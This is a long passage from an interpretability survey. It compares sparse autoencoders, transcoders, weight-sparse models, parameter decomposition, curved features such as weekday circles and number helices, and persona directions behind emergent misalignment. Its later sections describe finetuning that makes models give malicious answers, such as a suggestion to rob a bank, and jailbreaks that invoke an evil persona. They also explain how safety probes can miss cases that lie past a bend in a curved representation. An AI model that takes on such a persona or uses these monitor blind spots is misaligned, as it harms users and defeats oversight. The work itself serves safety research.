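Like an SAE, a CLT has a linear encoder and a sparsity penalty, so the doubts raised by the random-baseline tests extend to its features. It also loses information, as an SAE does. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. The error terms at least show where information is missing, which a list of SAE latents does not.

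The CLT's features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became narrower as the CLT grew. Grouping features by hand solves this for one prompt, but another prompt may activate different features in the group.

Mistaken labels are another shared problem. Two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible inputs, so the team could check exactly when each feature was active, and they found that several of their labels based on ordinary text were wrong. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had looked like a feature for any sum ending in 5. Features for refusal can't be checked against a complete list of inputs, so mistakes about them would be harder to notice.

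Superposition makes it harder to find connections that hold on every prompt. The research model appears to have many spurious connections, like the one between "code" and the French-question neuron in the toy network. Even among its strongest positive connections, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

One remedy is to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together. But this also discards some connections that matter, such as those where one feature always suppresses another, because the two are never active together. Most published circuits therefore describe single prompts, and a graph for one prompt can't show whether the same mechanism operates on others.

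### Weaknesses of circuit tracing alone

Keeping the attention patterns fixed means a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it matched the current word, "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this mechanism in small models by studying attention heads directly.

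A multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended gave a similar result. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following "(B)", without showing how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases and considered the graphs for them "essentially useless".

The graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names suppress. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are missing from the graph. The team found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

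A further weakness of transcoders is that they can produce the right output by a route that the model doesn't use. This is because they imitate a computation, whereas an SAE only has to reproduce an activation. In the Copenhagen example, single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT's shorter graph leaves out this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

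None of these problems depends on whether features are linear or sparse, so circuit tracing could fail even with a perfect dictionary.

### Training models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models whose neurons would be easier to understand, so that tracing circuits would not require a dictionary. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

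The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as many nodes as they could while still reaching a fixed level of performance, replacing each removed node's activation with its average. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP has a positive activation on both kinds of opening mark, and another has a positive activation on double marks and a negative one on single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.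 Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit explains where the model attends and why.

A circuit for nested lists detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal, just as long inputs diluted the scores of the averaging probes in Gemini. As predicted, the model failed to add the second closing bracket on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they may use a similar circuit.

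*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights had meanings that could be explained and tested one weight at a time, a far larger share than in dense models.

This approach doesn't require ordinary models to have sparse features, because training makes the new model sparse. Gao and colleagues also kept only about one in four activations nonzero. But the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In harder tasks, some nodes still mixed several concepts. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models to match frontier models.

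To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model beside it and connect the two with "bridges" that translate activations in both directions. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. Each bridge has a linear encoder with a sparse output and a linear decoder, and they note that it can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder. Applying the method to existing models therefore brings back something close to the learned feature dictionary it had avoided.

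### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up an existing model's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They looked for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any input. Their method worked only on toy models, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) extended it to slightly larger ones.

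Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) reached a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It has four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. Applied to an activation h, each subcomponent outputs u_c(v_c·h). If v_c is the French direction from before, (0.6, 0.8), and h is the English question, (0.8, −0.6), then v_c·h = 0, and removing the subcomponent changes nothing.

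A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training keeps these estimates low, but it also requires the model's output to stay almost the same when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is wholly or partly removed. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to the same output. Removing both has no effect, but removing either one changes the output by 3, so both have to count as important.

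This requirement discourages overly narrow components. If a decomposition split one mechanism into 100 near-copies and marked only one as important on each input, the other 99 could be switched back on, and the output would be far too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders trained on the same model used almost every feature they were given.

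In the main experiment, each token needed 205 subcomponents on average, about 2% of those in use. With only the needed ones switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original did 8 to 12% of the way through its training. The method balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders when each was trained in its usual way, but not when their training objectives were matched.

The method made more progress on attention. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, that behaviour came largely from one pair of subcomponents spread over several heads, and removing their interaction destroyed attention to recent tokens in all those heads. Patching one head at a time could easily miss a mechanism like this. Both subcomponents were important on more than 96% of tokens, so the method can find a mechanism that is almost always in use,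 even though it favours sparse ones.

The decomposition is not very robust, though. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, but they don't know how much is enough. They also traced circuits between subcomponents, but acknowledge that the circuits don't yet explain the non-linear interactions.

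Each subcomponent reads the activation along a single direction, v_c. Any matrix can be written as a sum of such subcomponents, so this doesn't amount to assuming the linear representation hypothesis. The method instead assumes that the model needs only a few subcomponents at a time, that they are meaningful, and that training finds them. It still requires sparsity, but of the weights in use rather than of the features in an activation.

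### One circuit programme or two

| Approach | What it drops | What it adds | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | None of an SAE's main assumptions | Attention patterns taken as given, and a transcoder that computes as the model does | Claude 3.5 Haiku, on about a quarter of prompts |
| Activation patching | Sparse and linear features | A behaviour that depends on a few large components | GPT-2 small, for the gift circuit |
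| Weight-sparse transformers | A learned dictionary, unless bridges are used | A costly, specially trained model | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Parameter decomposition | Sparse features in the activations | Few weight components needed per input, and training that finds them | 67 million parameters |

Circuit analysis should be counted as two programmes, one that uses a learned feature dictionary and one that doesn't. If features were dense, circuit tracing and SAE auditing would fail, but activation patching would not. Parameter decomposition could also still work if the model used only a few of its weight components at a time.

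Both programmes need the model's behaviour to have a reasonably short description, so they are not independent. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that networks don't use all their mechanisms on every input. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

We can illustrate this with invented correlations and the formula for the effective number of bets. If every pair among SAE auditing, circuits of learned features, and circuits without a dictionary had a correlation of 0.6, the three would count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.6) ≈ 1.4 independent programmes. If the two that need a dictionary had a correlation of 0.6 with each other and the other pairs had 0.1, the average would be about 0.27 and the three would count as almost 2.

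That figure measures how well the risk is spread and doesn't account for how far each programme has come. Weight-sparse training and parameter decomposition have worked only on models far smaller than those in commercial use. If sparse dictionaries failed, a team auditing a frontier model could still use patching to find which components matter, but it would not yet have a tested replacement for a graph of features with readable meanings.

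## Days of the week, numbers and line lengths: features that are not single directions

Most of the comparisons so far involved concepts that a linear method could read, so they show how the four methods differ when their shared premise holds. To test whether the methods fail together when it doesn't, we need features that clearly do not lie along a single direction. Researchers have described several since 2024, mostly for quantities with an obvious order, such as dates and numbers. Each is evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, but they undermine the four methods to very different degrees.

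### Days and months on circles

A feature with several coordinates isn't always a problem for the hypothesis. Latitude and longitude take two numbers, but they vary mostly independently, so we can treat them as two ordinary features. Dog breeds may take many dimensions, but a dog usually has one breed, so we can treat each breed as its own feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it in either of these ways.

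Engels et al. used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for irreducible features. They grouped latents with similar directions and plotted the activations reconstructed from each group alone. In GPT-2, the plot for one group showed the seven days of the week in order around a circle. Plots for two other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

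Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, so a model can have a readable circle that doesn't help it calculate dates.

For the two more capable models, the team fitted a linear map from the activation to a circle. They moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about that day.

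They also tried the plane that the SAE found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. It worked slightly less well there than a plane fitted directly to that layer's activations. But it still worked in layer 6, where the directly fitted plane had almost no effect. So the SAE may have found something more stable than the supervised method did, although no single latent represented it.

### The week in coordinates

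A two-number example shows what each method does with such a circle. If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day k has the position

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

The table lists these positions and the dot product of each with Wednesday's. It also shows the result of adding (−0.38, 0.78), the vector that turns Monday into Tuesday, to each position. The last column gives the day whose direction is closest to that result.

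| Day | Position | Dot product with Wednesday | After adding (−0.38, 0.78) | Closest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | −0.22 | (0.62, 0.78) | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 | (0.25, 1.56) | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1 | (−0.60, 1.76) | Wednesday |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0.62 | (−1.28, 1.22) | Thursday |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.22 | (−1.28, 0.35) | Thursday |
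| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.90 | (−0.60, −0.19) | Friday |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.90 | (0.25, 0) | Monday |

A linear probe with two outputs recovers both coordinates, and the angle then gives the day. A probe with one output can detect Wednesday perfectly, because a threshold of 0.8 separates it from every other day. Such a probe can also detect any unbroken run of days, such as the weekend. But no such probe can detect "Monday or Wednesday", because the line from Monday to Wednesday crosses the line from Tuesday to Thursday. Any straight boundary with Monday and Wednesday on one side would therefore have Tuesday or Thursday on that side too.

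Steering does much worse. The vector that moves Monday forward by a day leaves Wednesday and Thursday where they were and moves Friday and Saturday back. Most results are also far from the circle, at distances from the centre between 0.25 and 1.86. Averaging over more examples doesn't help. The seven steps from each day to the next go once around the circle and therefore add up to zero, so the difference-in-means vector for "one day later" is exactly zero.

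A rotation can move any day forward by one, which the fixed vector can't do. We multiply the day's position by the matrix with rows (0.62, −0.78) and (0.78, 0.62). Friday becomes (−0.22, −0.97), which is Saturday. This is still linear algebra, but the change to the activation now depends on its starting position.

A fixed vector can work if we instead want the model to treat every day as Tuesday. We can add a large multiple of Tuesday's direction, and the result will point roughly towards Tuesday whichever day we started from. The result will also be well outside the circle, which may have side effects.

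An SAE can reconstruct all seven days with one latent per day. Each latent is active at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty for each day is λ. Four latents pointing both ways along the two axes would also reconstruct every day exactly, but Tuesday would need two of them, at strengths 0.62 and 0.78, giving a penalty of 1.40λ. Training therefore favours seven latents for a two-dimensional feature.

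A quantity that varies continuously around the circle would need even more latents. With one latent active at a time, the worst squared error is 0.19 for 7 evenly spaced latents and 0.05 for 14, so a larger dictionary would probably divide the circle more finely. An auditor reading the dictionary would see a long list of separate latents, with no indication that they belong together. Engels and colleagues had to group the latents afterwards to recover the circle.

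### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more elaborate curve in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They describe the representation of a number a as a linear function of nine quantities. One is a itself, and the others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The plain a gives a straight line and each T gives a circle, so together they make a generalised helix.

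The circle for T = 10 represents a number's last digit, so 7, 37 and 47 are all at 7/10 of a turn, or 252 degrees. To add 5 to 37, we add the angle for 5, 180 degrees, and get 432 degrees. This is 72 degrees past a full turn, which represents a last digit of 2, as in 37 + 5 = 42. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add numbers by this method, called the Clock algorithm.

To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on an addition problem with one number changed and inserted an activation for the original number. In the best layer, copying the whole activation raised the model's score for the original answer by 8.34. An activation rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.21, one rebuilt from the nine directions of greatest variation by 6.13, and one rebuilt from a polynomial of the same size by 3.09. As a control, they fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, which had no causal effect.

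The helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation on three other tasks, including integer division, so it probably isn't the complete representation of a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate how the model combines two helices into one.

But patching GPT-J's built-in components, which works for curved features too, still showed where the model adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

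### Counting characters to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku's ability to keep lines within a length limit, a skill the model learned from ordinary training text. If the limit is 50 characters and a line already has 42, "tin" still fits but "aluminum" doesn't. The model breaks lines in the right places even though its input consists of tokens and doesn't include their lengths.

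When the team averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Yet a linear probe predicted the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this would mean a typical error of about 5 characters. A researcher who ran only the probe would have reported a linear feature.

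The curve is a compromise between telling counts apart and using few dimensions. If the counts lay on a straight line with enough room to distinguish neighbours, the largest would need an enormous activation. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A circle would need only two, but neighbouring counts would be just 2.4 degrees apart. The dot product would then fall only from 1 for the right count to 0.999 for the next, compared with 0.62 for neighbouring weekdays. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps nearby counts further apart than a circle would.

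The team used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its features represented this curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two were active at once. Together they reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks. When the team removed the six-dimensional subspace, the model's predictions became much worse only where a line break was due. Changing the position within that subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

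The model also rotates the curve. One attention head compares the number of characters so far in the line with the line width, which has a similar curve. In the activation, the two curves are poorly aligned, with cosines of at most about 0.25. The head's weights rotate them so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, which makes the head respond when the end of the line is near. If each quantity had a single direction, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and their product does not naturally indicate whether they are close.

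By its final layers, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't, and this boundary predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. The same computation therefore uses both linear and curved representations.

This case supports SAE-like dictionaries as a tool for discovery. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the skill with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were training probes for the wrong quantities. They learned what to look for from the dictionary's features. But the features also split one curve into many interacting pieces, which the team calls a "complexity tax". Finding the simpler description took the researchers a lot of time, and was possible only because they could say what the curve measured.

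### How much curvature harms each method

| Method | Effect of a curved feature | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit of built-in components | None | None needed |
| Linear probe | Detects single values and unbroken ranges, but not every combination | More outputs, or several probes |
| SAE, or circuit of learned features | Splits one feature into many latents | Group the latents afterwards |
| Steering with one fixed vector | Can move some inputs the wrong way | Rotation, or a path along the curve |

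SAEs rank above steering here because a fragmented description can still lead a researcher to the right feature, as it did for line lengths, whereas a steering vector that moves Friday to Thursday gives the wrong result. Steering could rank higher for someone who only wants to push a model towards one value.

The ranking also bears on how correlated the programmes are. The earlier calculation gave every programme a 0.5 chance of success if the shared premise held and 0.1 if it did not, so any two had a correlation of 0.14. Suppose probing instead has a 0.4 chance when the premise fails, because a curve does it little harm, and steering still has 0.1. The covariance of the two becomes

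0.7 × 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.4) × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.0084,

and their correlation drops to about 0.03. The numbers are invented, but the point is general: a failed premise that seriously harms only one of two methods does little to make them fail together.

### Steering along the curve

If straight-line steering is the weakest method when activations lie on a curve, an obvious fix is to steer along the curve. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.2 1B in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched that distribution. The activations for different means lay along a smooth curve.

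They then tried to shift the mean of the model's estimate from 300 to 500. Moving the activations halfway along the straight line towards those for 700 produced a mean of 500, but the predicted numbers were much too spread out. Moving them along the curve also changed the mean, but kept the spread much closer to the original. An independent reproduction found the same difference.

In this experiment, linear probes trained on every mean from 300 to 700 could tell them apart with 87 to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained only to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve, a limitation that doesn't appear in the weekday example. A safety monitor could have the same weakness if its developers trained it only on mild cases and the severe ones lay past a bend in a similar curve.

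*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of steering on weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering from Monday to Thursday along the fitted curve moved the most likely answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that were not neighbours, and around the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. In the toy circle, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre and far from every day.

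They also measured how well distances between activations matched distances between the model's output distributions. For weekdays, the correlation was 0.99 with activation distance measured along the curve and 0.89 with it measured in a straight line. For ages, it was 0.999 and 0.36. These figures partly reflect how the team measured distance. The activation curve and the output curve pass through the same values in the same order, so if the steps are roughly even, distances along both curves grow with the number of steps and must correlate strongly. The steering results are better evidence that following the curve matters.

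### A ring or seven spokes

Following a curve makes sense only if the points between the known values mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this for weekdays: "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim reproduced this shift in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) but doubt that it represents time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size.

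They also asked the model to continue sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push perpendicular to the ring's plane, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to represent time of day along an ordinary direction, separate from the ring.

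The effect of steering also depended on the layer. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28, close to the output, and found smooth transitions. When Gupta and colleagues moved around the ring in equal steps at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. Part of this pattern came from the output scores for the names of the days, though a weaker version remained without them. They also warn that days of the week are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

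If they are right, seven latents are a reasonable description of the week, and an SAE loses only the order of the days. A fixed vector for "one day later" fails either way, because the positions of the seven days are enough to make it fail. The advantage of steering along the arc would be smaller than it seemed, since the activations between the days would represent nothing in particular.

### Amending the hypothesis or replacing it

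Defenders of the linear hypothesis can say that these cases require only a small change. Engels and colleagues note that their circles are linear in one sense, because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Their amended hypothesis replaces the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … with

V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers and each Vᵢ is a matrix that places the list in its own nearly perpendicular subspace. French would still have one number, but the day of the week would have two. On this view, researchers can keep most of their tools and allow a few more dimensions.

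Others think single directions were the wrong unit of analysis. Wurgaft and colleagues describe steering as a search for the right geometry instead of the right direction, and Sarfati and colleagues think a single linear direction is often inadequate for a whole range of values. Gurnee and colleagues needed the shape of the curve to explain how the attention head compares the character count with the line width, because knowing that the count lies in a six-dimensional subspace wasn't enough. They still regard features and curves as two descriptions of the same thing.

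The amendment seems to be enough for detection, but not for steering or explaining a computation. It also has to specify that the subspaces are small. Otherwise the claim would be trivially true, because any 150 points fit into a subspace of at most 150 dimensions.

One known representation does not fit even the amended version. Lee and colleagues describe work by Csordás and colleagues (2024) on GRUs, recurrent networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary. These networks represented a token's position by the size of the activation rather than its direction, in concentric layers like those of an onion.

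The difficulty is roughly like that of a network storing two digits, 3 and 7, as the single number 0.37. The first digit is easy to estimate from the size of the number. The second is fully recoverable, but no linear function of 0.37 can isolate it, because the first digit always has ten times the effect. The digits can't have separate subspaces either, since there is only one dimension. A linear probe and a fixed steering vector would both fail for the second digit, and an SAE would have no direction to assign to it. If the concepts that matter for safety were stored this way, the three methods would all fail on them. But these were small recurrent networks, and the models that safety researchers worry about are almost all transformers.

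Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 against dropping the linear constraint altogether, because an unrestricted non-linear map between activations and concepts can fit almost any explanation to a model. For example, even a network with random weights will usually produce seven different activations for the seven days of the week. A lookup table can convert each activation into a position on a circle, a line or any other shape, and convert that position back into the activation. An experimenter who changed the position and converted it back would change the day, and the result would appear to confirm whichever shape she had chosen.

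The studies of circles and helices avoid this problem by keeping the map linear. Engels and colleagues allowed only a linear function from the activation to the circle, and the helix is a linear function of nine fixed quantities. Such a fit can fail, as it did when Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers. Some linear constraint therefore helps even people who reject the strong hypothesis, because it makes their explanations testable.

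### Whether any safety-relevant feature is curved

Lee and colleagues list no counterexample that a safety monitor would look for. Besides the ones above, their counterexamples include the periodic table, handwritten digits and the word "an". Honesty, refusal, sycophancy and deception are all in the list of features with evidence for linear representation. In the studies discussed here, the closest thing to a safety-relevant counterexample is Braun's suggestion that some behaviours resist steering because the model represents them non-linearly, but nobody in that study observed a curved representation.

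This is only partly reassuring, because researchers found curves where they already knew the order of the values, and it is much less obvious how to order examples of deception. Engels and colleagues found few irreducible features that they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

An accurate probe doesn't rule out a curved feature. The probe for Wednesday works perfectly, and the linear probe for line lengths had an R² of 0.985, although days and line lengths both lie on curves. Developers could learn more by repeating a test that Sarfati and colleagues ran on means. They would train a probe on one part of the range, such as mild and moderate flattery, and check whether it still separates moderate from extreme flattery. If it doesn't, they need examples from the whole range and should be wary of steering with one fixed vector.

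## Persona and emotion directions found by several methods

Researchers have found curved representations mainly for quantities such as dates and numbers. Three teams used different methods to look for what makes a model behave maliciously, and all of them found directions. The methods have therefore all succeeded on at least one problem that matters for safety, though it is less clear how much we can conclude from their agreement.

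In 2025 Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were malicious, as were 6% of its answers to a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

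### Three ways to find a direction

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got the same effect by finetuning on bad advice. After GPT-4o was finetuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the model's middle layer. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after harmful finetuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

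They called the strongest one the "toxic persona" latent, because in ordinary text it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the finetuned models less misaligned. The change in its activation also worked as a detector, separating every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one, although they had picked the latent partly because it rose in many of these models. More usefully, it rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which their behavioural test found no misalignment.

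Soligo and colleagues used difference-in-means instead. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team subtracted a small misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing the vector's direction from several misaligned models made them more aligned.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic built "persona vectors" for traits such as evil. They also subtracted average activations, but they got the contrast by instructing the model to behave in opposite ways, so they didn't need a misaligned model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Developers can use the vector to monitor or suppress the trait and, according to *Concept Influence* (2026), to identify finetuning data likely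 to cause it. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), jailbreaks that succeeded by invoking an evil persona moved activations strongly along the evil vector, whereas malicious requests that failed hardly moved them.

In a later experiment, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, read the same answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. For each of four subject areas, these differences gave a four-dimensional subspace. Removing the subspaces' shared structure from the activations throughout harmful finetuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared structure to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing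 it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the removal may have blocked more than the persona.

### Whether the methods found the same direction

Nobody seems to have compared all three kinds of direction within one model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They train a single dictionary on a model before and after finetuning, with an extra loss term for capturing what finetuning changed. In Qwen2.5 7B, the closest match between a latent and a persona vector had a cosine of only about 0.17, an angle of about 80 degrees.

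That is still more than chance would produce. The activations have 3,584 dimensions and the dictionary has about 18,000 latents, so the best match among random directions would have a cosine of roughly

√(2 ln 18,000 / 3,584) ≈ 0.07.

Two vectors this far apart could also have similar effects. Suppose the model's behaviour depends on one direction, and each vector has a cosine of 0.41 with it. If the vectors' remaining components are orthogonal to each other, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.41² ≈ 0.17, yet both push the model the same way. The methods may therefore have found the same mechanism despite the low cosine, but a developer would still need to test both a latent and a persona vector before treating them as interchangeable.

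Researchers have also compared directions between models finetuned on different data. Soligo and colleagues found cosines mostly above 0.8 and concluded that models converge on one representation of misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In the open model Olmo 3.1 32B, they found an average cosine of 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. In another model, the direction from medical advice rewritten as computer code had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction from the original advice.

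The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time before any direction was removed. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so removing the insecure-code direction can't have removed much of the medical-advice one. It presumably removed something that had been suppressing misaligned answers.

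Nadaf's results seem to contradict this, because code was one of the four subject areas and shared most of the common structure. The results may differ because Nadaf compared identical text, whereas a difference between aligned and misaligned answers may also capture their content or style, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns about its own direction. The low cosines may therefore partly reflect the difference between code and advice. But Nadaf tested only one model, and Li and colleagues compared directions in two others, so this explanation needs a direct test.

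SAE studies show the same mix of agreement and noise. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that harmful finetuning strengthened latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay in all four models it examined. It weakened latents for refusal and empathy. Most of the latents that changed a lot had no apparent connection to alignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data.

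### What the agreement proves

All three methods can only return directions. Two groups of activations with different averages always have a difference vector, and an SAE breaks activations into directions whatever their real structure. So the fact that each team found a direction is not evidence for linearity.

The interventions are better evidence because they could have failed, but some would also succeed if the feature lay along a curve. In the weekday example, the days lay on a circle, yet adding a large multiple of Tuesday's direction still pushed every day roughly towards Tuesday. Similarly, if a model stored degrees of malice along a curve, adding a vector that points towards the malicious end could still make the model malicious.

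The earlier invented numbers show how much this matters. The linear premise held with probability 0.7, and each method then succeeded with probability 0.5. If each method has a 0.1 chance of success without the premise, three successes raise the probability of the premise above 0.99. If a curved representation would still let each method find a working vector with probability 0.4, the result is only

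0.7 × 0.5³ / (0.7 × 0.5³ + 0.3 × 0.4³) ≈ 0.82.

The agreement between methods is evidence of some real linear structure, especially since removing a few dimensions was enough to prevent the misalignment in Nadaf's experiment. It is weaker evidence that misalignment has a single direction. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent did cause factual errors. Models finetuned on different data also misbehaved in different ways, and no model's misbehavior matched the effect of any one latent. A small subspace fits these results better than a single direction.

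The agreement between methods is more reassuring for anyone who only wants to control the behaviour. If OpenAI's SAE had failed, the team could have tried a difference in means instead. The methods are only partial substitutes, though, because they need different inputs. Soligo and colleagues needed examples of misaligned answers, and Chen and colleagues needed a named trait. When Wang and colleagues used only the finetuning data, without the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were among the 100 latents that rose most.

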